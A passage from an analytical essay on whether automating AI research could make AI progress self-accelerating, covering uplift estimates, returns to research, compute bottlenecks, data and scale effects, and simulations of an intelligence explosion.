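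The estimate is more sensitive to β, which Kwa fixed at 0.5 but acknowledged is very uncertain. The uplift is about 3.5 with β = 0.6 and about 1.9 with β = 0.3. The uplift stays above twofold only if coding took more than a third of researchers' time before AI.

Kwa also allowed for the possibility that AI speeds up important code less than routine code, which lowered the estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66. But the most serious objections concern the value of the extra lines. AI systems may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers who had completed tasks both with and without AI wrote code between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use it. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and Kwa's estimate to between 1.84 and 2.08.

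Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase. Code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, to eight times the old level within the next two quarters. Newer models don't seem to write much longer code than the ones they replaced. This is a reasonable argument that longer code doesn't explain the whole rise, although people who no longer have time to read their code may let it grow longer.

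Some of the code may also be barely useful. Kwa mentions METR colleagues who redid a project's entire statistical analysis as a single check, which they would never have done by hand. Researchers may write more code simply because they enjoy working with agents, which would violate the assumption that they divide their time well. Anthropic's total also includes code for its commercial products, which does little to speed up research.

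Together, these objections have a larger effect. Suppose AI-written code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it is worthless. The eightfold increase then shrinks to about 2.7-fold, and the square root of that is an uplift of only 1.6. But the basic formula assumes that AI helps only with code. If it also makes the other work 1.3 times as productive, the original estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and Kwa thinks an uplift below twofold is unlikely. Others at METR disagree. Measuring how much of the new code researchers use would narrow the range more than refining the formula further.

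Even an uplift of 2.83 may raise the pace of AI progress by much less. In the system card published with Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration from AI "well short of" a sustained doubling and attributed it mainly to engineering. Kwa cites a proposal by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that the pace of progress rises with researchers' speed to the power 0.55 and with compute to the power 0.45. On that formula, with compute fixed, an uplift of 2.83 makes progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

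## Diminishing returns to research

Whether automation can keep speeding up progress depends on how fast research gets harder, which Good's argument left open. Economists measure this with research productivity, the growth rate of a technology divided by the effort put into improving it. If 100 researchers raise a crop's yield by 2 percent a year, and a generation later the same growth rate takes 200 researchers, research productivity has halved.

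### Chips, crops and the US economy

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured research productivity across industries, products and firms. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen to about an eighteenth of its earlier level. In crop yields and medical research, too, research effort has risen steeply while each researcher contributes less growth.

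The pattern also holds for the US economy as a whole. Economists measure its technology by total factor productivity, the part of output that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. From 1948 to 2014, this productivity grew by an average of 1.41 percent a year, while research effort grew by 5.15 percent. Over the whole period, effort rose nearly thirtyfold and productivity about 2.5-fold.

Critics have mostly attacked the measure of effort. For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues measured effort by dividing total investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. College graduates in 1949 are not closely comparable to those in 2015, and much of what raises productivity may never appear as intellectual property. Bloom and colleagues knew that research effort is hard to count. They wanted to include the falling price of light, but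 saw no way to add up all the research behind the better generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that lowered it.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tested whether the US figures show any effect of research effort on productivity and found only weak evidence of one. If effort had no effect, chance would produce a link this strong about 13 percent of the time. They think this strengthens a 2021 critique by Guzey and colleagues, who argued that reasonable changes to the measure of effort would change the results, especially for Moore's law.

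Hardly anyone believes that research has no effect on technology, so this count of researchers may be the wrong one. A bad count would also make the measured fall in research productivity unreliable. The finding for chips looks more reliable, because an 18-fold increase leaves a lot of room for error.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether percentage growth is the right measure of research output. A team that adds two bushels per acre to a crop's yield every year makes the same absolute gain each year, but a smaller percentage gain. For AI research, though, percentages are the natural unit, because doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, whatever the starting level.

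### The Jones law

Research productivity combines two effects, the gain from extra effort and the growing difficulty of the problems. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation that separates them. With A for algorithmic efficiency and R for research effort, and units that make the constant equal to 1, it is

rate of improvement of A = R^λ · A^(1−β).

Research effort here means the combined input from people, AI labour and experimental compute, which is the computing power that researchers spend on trying out ideas. The left side is the amount that research adds to A in a year. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

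growth rate of A = R^λ · A^(−β).

The exponent λ describes the effect of extra research effort, R, at a given moment. Doubling R multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, so progress is twice as fast if λ is 1 and about 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5. Economists often expect λ to be below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others. Erdil and colleagues cite a survey of many earlier estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind.

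The exponent β describes how much harder research gets as the technology improves. If β is zero, research doesn't get harder, and a team of constant size sustains exponential growth. If β is 1, the same team adds a constant amount each year. In general, each doubling of the technology level A takes a team of constant size 2^β times as long as the previous one. Bloom and colleagues' central estimate of β for the US economy is 3.1, assuming that λ is 1. At that value, each doubling of productivity takes almost nine times as much research effort as the one before.

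Companies and countries have kept progress steady by adding researchers. The growth rate of A stays constant only if R^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β. When R grows at a steady rate, R^λ grows λ times as fast as R, and A^β grows β times as fast as A. Setting the two equal gives

λ × growth of R = β × growth of A,

and therefore

r = λ/β = growth of A / growth of R.

This ratio, r, is the return to research. If r is 2, every doubling of effort sustains two doublings of efficiency. For the US economy, dividing 1.41 by 5.15 gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' β of 3.1 implies 0.32, and a statistical fit by Erdil and colleagues gives about 0.25. These three figures agree because they come from the same data, so their agreement is not evidence against the objection that the count of researchers may be wrong.

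r is much higher for chips than for the economy at large. In 40 years of Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings, so r is nearly 5. Ideas became harder to find in both cases, but a given increase in effort produced far more progress in chips. Research productivity falls whenever β is above zero and A is growing, so we can't use its fall to determine whether AI research could compound, which depends on the size of r.

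### When AI does all the research

Chips didn't design their successors, so even an r of 5 never made their progress run away. Suppose now that AI does all AI research, and that each doubling of A doubles the AI labour that a fixed stock of chips can supply. If labour is the only input, R is proportional to A. Replacing R with A in the Jones law gives

growth rate of A = A^(λ−β), times a constant.

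Each time A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Doublings get shorter if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. The table shows three cases in which β = 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| λ | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
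| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.87 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.23 | 6.5 years | 30 years |

In the first case, progress accelerates without outside help. In the last, it slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing, because the work required for each doubling grows faster than the workforce.

Successive doublings take less time if r is above 1 and more time if it is below 1, but the size of the change depends on the difference between β and λ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is again 1.2, yet each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, a much gentler acceleration. This matters in practice because researchers can often estimate r but not λ and β separately. When A and R have both grown steadily, many pairs of exponents fit the data equally well.

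A slowing process can still be fast at first. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assume that the first doubling after full automation takes one month and that, in the notation used here, λ is 1. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so AI software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year before progress slows much further. If r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. An outside observer might struggle to tell the two cases apart in the first couple of months, and the slower one would already be disruptive.

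Taken literally, the accelerating case in the table reaches infinity within eight years. The doublings take 12 months, then 10.4, then 9.1, and so on, and infinitely many of them fit in that time. No physical process can follow the equation that far. The sixtieth doubling would take about two and a half hours and bring A to more than a billion billion times its starting value. A training run that used 10^26 operations at the start would then need fewer than 100 million, which a phone can do in a fraction of a second. Learning from data takes some minimum amount of computation. Experiments also take time to run, and many can't start until others have finished, so no number of AI researchers could complete years of work in a few hours.

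The exponents would change as progress approached such limits, and r would fall below 1. Nobody knows how far away the limits are. Eth and Davidson think software could improve enormously before reaching them, but the equation can't show whether they are right because it includes no limits.

### Estimates of r for software

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software. The best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure the effect of each update on its playing strength. The developers have also published how much strength extra computing time adds, so Erdil and colleagues could convert each gain in strength into an equivalent saving of compute. They measured research effort by the number of tests the project ran each day on proposed changes.

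For the other four fields, they had only an average rate of improvement over several years, and measured effort by the number of people who published papers on the subject. The four are computer vision, which recognizes images; reinforcement learning, where the figures concern how much practice a system needs to learn a task; SAT solvers, which find values that satisfy logical formulas; and linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints.

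| Field | Central estimate of r | 90 percent range | Growth of A divided by growth of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | 1.7 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 4.2 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | 1.5 |

The range for chess is rough, calculated from the published standard error. Every range except the one for SAT solvers includes 1, so the data are consistent with both acceleration and slowdown.

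A high r doesn't require fast progress. SAT solvers doubled in efficiency only every two years, while computer vision did so every nine months. But the ratios in the last column imply that the number of authors grew by about 8 percent a year for SAT solvers and nearly doubled each year for computer vision. SAT solvers have a higher r because their progress took little extra effort. Their r could also be higher because the author count missed people who contributed from neighbouring fields.

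Simply dividing the growth rates can give a misleading r, as it does for chess. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent, which gives an r of 2.4. The full statistical fit gives a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, so r is 0.83. With those exponents, a 23 percent yearly rise in testing can sustain only about 19 percent growth in efficiency. The faster growth so far must then be temporary, and the program must not yet have reached the steady state that the division assumes. If effort hadn't grown at all, the division would give an infinite r for any amount of progress.

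Unlike the US data, the chess data also show a statistically significant link between effort and progress. Cause and effect could run both ways, though, since developers may test more when they have promising changes to try.

Which field's estimate deserves the most weight is a matter of judgement. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the most weight to chess because its data are the best, and treats the chess result as weak evidence against a runaway process. It still considers an r above 1 very plausible for software in general. Eth and Davidson give more weight to computer vision because it is closer to frontier AI, and they mention preliminary, unpublished work at Epoch AI in which language models had an r at least as high. They conclude that r is probably above 1. But the vision estimate rests on one growth rate and a count of authors, and its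 closeness to frontier AI doesn't make up for such thin data.

Another problem is that A in the model of automated research has to measure how efficiently AI researchers run, while the vision figures measure the compute needed for training. Reducing training compute doesn't by itself let a company run more copies of a finished model. Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use the savings to train a larger and more capable model, whose work may be worth more than that of extra copies. This is plausible, but it means that an r of exactly 1 is not a precise threshold for training efficiency.

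### How fast algorithms are improving

Any estimate for language models starts from the growth of algorithmic efficiency. The usual older figure comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023, which found that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months (range 5 to 14 months). Efficiency therefore grew roughly threefold per year (range 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold). The 700-fold saving since GPT-2 is in line with this, at about 2.5-fold per year.

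These figures cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leave out later stages such as reinforcement learning. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single techniques applied after pretraining often improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, at least on particular kinds of task.

Estimates that include these gains tend to be higher. Cunningham and colleagues list a 2025 estimate of 3.5-fold growth a year for all of training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, estimates about sixfold, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives tenfold. The later studies count kinds of improvement that the earlier ones ignored, so the increase from threefold to tenfold doesn't show that algorithmic progress has sped up by that much.

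The newer figures are also less certain. Researchers estimate efficiency gains by subtracting the effect of extra training compute from the total gain in capability, and outsiders know little about how much compute models have used since 2024. If researchers overestimate a new model's compute, they underestimate how much of its improvement came from better methods. Some efficiency gains also depend on the scale of training, so a single number can't describe them all.

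Calculating r also requires a growth rate for research effort. Cunningham and colleagues average the growth rates of researchers, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI for research, weighting each by its share of spending. They estimate that the first two have each roughly tripled every year. The third was probably small until coding agents became common. Since efficiency is also tripling, they calculate an r of 1, which is the threshold.

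Small changes to the inputs push that figure to either side. The table counts how many times A doubles for each doubling of R.

| Yearly growth of A | Time for A to double | r if R triples each year | r if R grows fivefold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 3.5-fold | 6.6 months | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 2.1 | 1.4 |

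The last column is there because effort may now be growing much faster than before. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Suppose such use averaged 5 percent of a company's research spending over that time, while its other inputs kept tripling each year. Research effort would then have grown about 2.1-fold in those six months, compared with 1.7-fold without the coding models. Pairing a recent estimate of efficiency growth with an older estimate of effort growth would therefore overstate r.

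### The effect of leaving out experimental compute

Most of the estimates for software count people and ignore the compute they use, even though experiments take up a large part of research budgets. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and other training that did not lead directly to a public model.

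Leaving out an input makes r too high if that input grew faster than the ones included. Suppose that each year a field's researchers double, their experimental compute quadruples, and efficiency triples. Tripling is 1.58 doublings, so someone who counts only researchers gets an r of 1.58, which looks like evidence for acceleration. Now suppose pay makes up a third of research spending and compute two thirds. If the field divides its money sensibly, these shares are also the right weights for combining the two inputs. Effort then doubles 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 1.67 times a year, and r is 0.95, which looks like evidence against acceleration.

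The error disappears if people and compute grow at the same rate, as in Cunningham and colleagues' figures, and reverses if the number of people grows faster. For most of the history of deep learning, compute seems to have grown faster. The compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and experiments have probably followed the same trend. The computer vision estimate, which counts only authors in a field where their number nearly doubled each year, is therefore probably too high. Chess, the only field in the table where effort was measured by the number of experiments, has the lowest r, but a single case isn't enough to show that this is the reason.

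Other omissions have the opposite effect and make estimates of r too low. A company's headcount leaves out the academics and competitors whose ideas it uses. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a new field, a narrow count often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. Dividing by this faster growth lowers the estimate of r. This could affect estimates based on a few leading AI companies, whose staff have grown two- to threefold a year.

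Better statistics can't fully fix these problems, because people, compute and efficiency have grown together. Epoch AI notes that software and hardware have improved at similarly rapid rates. One explanation is that faster hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas, some of which save compute. If so, some of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers would have been impossible without better chips.

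Automated research would separate the inputs for the first time, since a company could multiply its AI labour much faster than its stock of chips. An r above 1 would then no longer guarantee acceleration, because R would rise by less than A. How much less depends on whether extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined this using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour and compute could substitute for each other in their basic model, but not when they accounted for the growing size of the models on which companies must test their ideas.

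## When the research loop becomes self-sustaining

A return to research above 1 would be enough for progress to keep accelerating if AI did all AI research and extra thinking could always make up for missing experiments. But people still do much of the work, and nobody knows how much research a slightly more capable model adds. Cunningham and colleagues therefore derive a more general condition by following one improvement around the loop.

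### Three links

Suppose researchers find a way to make training more efficient. The next model is then more capable for the same compute. It adds to research effort, and the extra effort leads to further gains in efficiency. The acceleration sustains itself if each round produces a proportionally larger gain than the gain that started the round.

Three numbers describe how strong the links are. They measure growth in natural logarithms, so 0.01 is about 1 percent growth and 0.69 is a doubling.

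- c is the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency: the ECI points gained per unit of growth in A, with training compute fixed.
- u is the response of research effort to capability: the growth in R per ECI point.
- r is the return to research: the growth in A that each unit of growth in R sustains.

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

r × u × c > 1.

It follows from the Jones law. If c and u are constant, R is proportional to A^(uc), and substituting this for R gives

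growth rate of A = A^(λuc − β), times a constant.

The growth rate rises with A if λuc is larger than β. Dividing by β and writing r for λ/β gives the condition.

The rule that r must exceed 1 holds only when u × c equals 1. This happens when AI does all the research and its labour is proportional to A, because a 1 percent rise in A then raises R by 1 percent. If AI can do only part of the research, u × c may be well below 1. It may also exceed 1, because a better model can be a better researcher as well as a cheaper one. Acceleration therefore doesn't require full automation, and full automation doesn't guarantee it.

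### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues used the values available in mid-2026 and took r as 1. Across many models, ECI scores rise by 6.5 points per unit of growth in training compute, or about 4.5 points per doubling. If better algorithms help in the same way as more compute, c is also 6.5.

They found almost no direct evidence on u, so they calculated how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. The threshold is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each ECI point must add about 15 percent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. On these figures, the loop would sustain itself if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

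For comparison, Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025. Suppose AI gave no uplift at the start of that period and a fourfold uplift at the end, as Anthropic's staff estimated. Then u is ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9 percent per point. The loop's strength is then 0.56, so each doubling of efficiency brings enough extra effort to sustain a little over half of another doubling. An average of 15 percent per point would have required an uplift of nearly twelvefold.

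The result depends heavily on the inputs.

| Change to the calibration | r | u | r × u × c |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.087 | 0.56 |
| The uplift applies only to labour, a third of research spending | 1.00 | 0.029 | 0.19 |
| Efficiency grows sixfold a year | 1.63 | 0.087 | 0.92 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 2.10 | 0.087 | 1.18 |
| Half of the uplift came with the last four points | 1.00 | 0.173 | 1.13 |

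The second row matters because making researchers four times as productive doesn't give them four times the experimental compute. The next two rows use newer estimates of algorithmic progress but still assume that effort triples each year, so they probably overstate r. The original figure also combines results from two models, since staff reported the fourfold uplift for Mythos Preview, while the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8.

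The last row shows the effect of averaging. The condition depends on what the latest ECI point adds, but 9 percent is an average over 16 points. If the uplift rose from 1 to 2 over the first 12 points and from 2 to 4 over the last four, the average would still be 9 percent, but the latest points would already be above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect u to rise this way because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that AI progress was probably not self-sustaining over the period but could soon become so.

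Company spending gives another way to estimate u. Estimates published by Villalobos and Atkinson in 2023 imply that an extra ECI point is worth the same as 15 to 30 percent more AI workers of the same quality. If companies divide their budgets well, u is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI workers. For u to reach 15 percent, that share would have to be about half if the extra point is worth 30 percent more workers, and the entire budget if it is worth 15 percent more. The estimates predate coding agents, and companies haven't published the share. In METR's note on the paper, two of the researchers call the calibration a loose first draft and say the most uncertain link is the effect of capability on algorithmic progress.

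### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI labour may grow much faster than the compute available for testing ideas. Whitfill and Wu show that the outcome then depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and experimental compute.

- If σ is above 1, labour can eventually make up for missing experiments, and fully automated research accelerates if r is above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research spending must exceed 1. With a share of one third, r would have to be above 3.
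- If σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort. Acceleration can then last only if research gets easier as it advances, in which case human researchers could have produced it without AI.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies changed their mix of compute and staff as prices changed. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of spending rose. This implies that compute can replace labour, with a σ of 2.58.

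But models were also growing. An experiment close to the size of the best model became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies spent a rising share of their budgets on compute, which implies that they couldn't easily do without such experiments. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour without extra experiments achieves nothing.

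We can't tell from the data which of the two versions is right. There are 27 yearly observations from four companies, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always one third of training compute. This implies that the number of possible frontier experiments never changed, which is a serious weakness in the version that gives the pessimistic answer.

Even if σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is below 1, research could speed up greatly before fixed compute limited it. Suppose labour and compute each account for half of research spending, and AI labour becomes unlimited while compute stays fixed. Research effort can then grow at most 2-fold if σ is 0.5 and 16-fold if σ is 0.8.

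AI researchers seem to think they could work around a shortage of compute. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) cites interviews in which researchers expected to progress only 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of their compute. They could run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully and waste less. But they were guessing about a situation few of them have faced, and a company with hundreds of times more AI labour would have far less than a tenth of today's compute per researcher.

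### Tasks that only people can do

People may also remain a bottleneck. Models of automated research usually treat AI labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough copies of a weak AI system could replace any researcher. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) rejects this because no number of first-year computer science students would match a leading AI researcher.

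Tadepalli distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does on them per unit of compute. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks it can't do limit overall progress. Each task gets less compute if AI only learns to do more of them, because the same supply is spread more thinly. Acceleration therefore needs a return above 1 on each, however high the other is.

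Some tasks can remain human forever in this model, provided their share shrinks fast enough. Tadepalli sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, to 0.61. At that value, each halving of the share of tasks that only humans can do raises the limit on research effort almost sixfold.

Tadepalli estimated how fast the share is shrinking using METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every four to seven months. The estimated return is 3.45 for the range of tasks (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of simulations. That figure ranged from zero when efficiency progress was in its slowest fifth to 85 percent when it was in its fastest fifth.

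The 49 percent applies only to whether AI labour can take over from people, because the model leaves out experimental compute. Even so, efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80 percent of the simulations, which shifts the doubt towards efficiency and away from the research tasks that AI can't yet do, where many sceptics focus.

### Efficiency gains that need large training runs

The calibration assumes that better algorithms help at any scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by trying to account for an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without various improvements. Together, the improvements gave less than a tenfold gain at the smallest scale.

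Much of the missing gain appeared only with more compute. The largest part came from replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. Its advantage was 352-fold when extrapolated to 2023 training budgets. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, added a further 3.7-fold gain. Together, these two changes made up 88 percent of the gains the study could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

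One discovery can therefore look like years of steady progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all include the same later improvement, which halves the compute they need. Their efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all relative to ordinary Transformers. The growth relative to LSTMs requires continued spending on compute but no new discoveries.

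If A has grown partly because training runs have grown, the estimate of r is too high for a world in which compute stays fixed. And if new algorithms need larger runs to be useful, c will fall once those runs stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues for efficiency growth of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. With effort tripling each year, the small-scale rate gives an r of 0.37, which raises the threshold for u from 15 to about 42 percent per ECI point.

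The experiments were small. The largest model had 29 million parameters, and the 352-fold figure comes from extending the experiments' trend to training runs hundreds of thousands of times larger. A slightly different trend for LSTMs would change the result considerably.

Cunningham and colleagues accept the finding but explain it differently. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. With compute fixed, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do. This is plausible, but nobody knows whether as many such methods exist.

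Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that the effect inflates r but argues that the inflation is small if companies compare successive models every few months. In an invented example, a company trains one model in 2025 and another in 2026 with three times the compute. The old algorithms would need 3.3 times as much compute as the company used in 2026 to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have grown 3.3-fold. Davidson would instead train a model with the new algorithms and 2025's compute. The old algorithms might need only 2.5 times as much compute to match that model.

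In this example, r falls by about a quarter. That matters when the estimates are so close to the threshold, since it would turn an r of 1.2 into 0.9. Davidson's argument also concerns measurements inside companies. Public estimates that compare models many years apart may be off by much more, because compute grew enormously in between.

### Kaplan's account of Anthropic's models

The best evidence from inside a company comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. Outsiders have typically overestimated how many operations the training used.

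Outside estimates of algorithmic progress have therefore probably been too low, and correcting them would raise the estimate of r. The figures are also evidence against the strongest version of the scale argument, which holds that only record-breaking training runs can advance the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news story, reports a similar conclusion from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that progress may speed up as AI takes on more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs don't get much larger.

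However, a lab can limit the size of a training run without limiting the compute it uses for the research behind that run, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The account is therefore a better answer to Gundlach and colleagues than to Whitfill and Wu, who are concerned about a shortage of experiments. Anthropic's runs may also have kept growing while staying below 10^26 operations, so its record doesn't show what would happen if they stopped growing.

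### Progress that comes from better data

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be better training data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Llama 2 with the later model Qwen3. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Qwen3 does much better on benchmarks, partly because its developers chose data to teach it the skills that benchmarks measure.

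Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effects of data and model design by combining old and new designs, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, with old and new collections of web text. Better data accounted for most of the improvement, though they warn against concluding that work on the models mattered much less.

The effect on the loop depends on who produces the data. If developers pay people to write problems and solutions, the data are an outside input, and the gains will shrink when that input stops growing. If AI systems can write and check the data, data production becomes part of the loop.

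Cunningham and colleagues think filtering web text gives a one-off gain, while later stages of training offer more room for automation. AI could, for example, build practice environments that automatically score a model's attempts at tasks. The experiments on self-training suggest this will work best where a reliable verifier exists. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2024 argument by Ho and colleagues that most algorithmic progress makes existing data go further. If so, data would be less of a constraint.

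### When agents run out of easy improvements

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. Let k be the share of possible improvements within the agent's reach, p the amount of searching that people do and a the amount that agents do. The share still undiscovered is

k·e^(−p−a) + (1 − k)·e^(−p).

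Suppose k is 0.4 and people do no searching. One unit of agent search finds 25 percent of the improvements, a second finds 9 percent, and two more find 5 percent between them. The agents can't find the other 60 percent, however much the company spends. Two runs of an agent are therefore worth much less than two researchers. When people resume searching, they find the remaining improvements at the same proportional rate as before. Each new generation of agents causes a one-off jump without changing the long-run pace.

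The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, is consistent with this. Across 77 records, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human invention, a training method called Muon, saved 21 percent. Two contributions from AI systems saved about 1.2 and 0.9 percent by making existing operations run faster. On the same problem, METR estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speed-up. Agents were cheaper at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

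In April 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents could find improvements worth between a week and a month of professional work. In their model, stronger agents can find harder improvements, and the loop becomes self-sustaining if each doubling of an agent's time horizon lets it find enough improvements to more than double the horizon of the next generation. Whether that happens depends on how many improvements are just too hard for today's agents to find, which we can't infer from their record on easier ones. Cunningham and Shetty also leave out the new easy improvements that people's discoveries make possible.

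The same difficulty weakens another possible loop. Better methods for running models get more AI labour from the same chips, and that labour can improve the methods further. Cunningham and colleagues show that this could push the total above the threshold even if the main loop is too weak. But this second loop adds little if agents have already found all the improvements they can.

Progress may also speed up only temporarily if AI is good at improving just some parts of training, because the other parts limit the total gain, as they did with AlphaEvolve's faster kernel. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary speedup a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where testing a change takes little compute, as in making models run faster, and least with new model designs, whose value may become clear only in runs that use a lot of compute.

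### Acceleration in some abilities and not others

The loop needs only the abilities that improve AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, the ability to find better algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful in the wider economy. Narrow capability could accelerate on its own, most likely in tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as optimising code and much of mathematics.

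Suppose efficiency doubles in 12 months, then in 10, then in 8. If each doubling adds the same amount to narrow capability, narrow capability accelerates too. But if the three doublings add 6, 4 and 2 points to some measure of broad capability, the monthly gain on that measure falls from 0.5 points to 0.4 and then to 0.25. The company's research would be speeding up while its models improved more and more slowly at everything else.

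The acceleration could stay narrow if other kinds of work depend on data that better algorithms can't supply, such as records of how businesses handle unusual problems. A narrow acceleration might also end early if major advances in AI require the judgement that it fails to produce. But a system that is good only at optimisation might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost any task.

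The distinction also complicates the calibration. An ECI point gained on one kind of test may add much more to research than a point gained on another, and a single value of u doesn't reflect this difference.

### How fast and how far a loop could run

In the Forethought paper, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden simulate what happens after full automation. They assume that each human researcher is replaced by 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, while the company's compute stays fixed. The outcome depends on three uncertain quantities.

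| Quantity | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2- to 32-fold | 8-fold |
| r at the start, adjusted for limited compute | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Further efficiency gains before software reaches its limits | 10^6- to 10^16-fold | about 10^10-fold |

The speed-up is far below 900-fold because researchers duplicate one another's work and share the same compute. Five researchers who answered a survey about such a scenario expected overall AI progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast.

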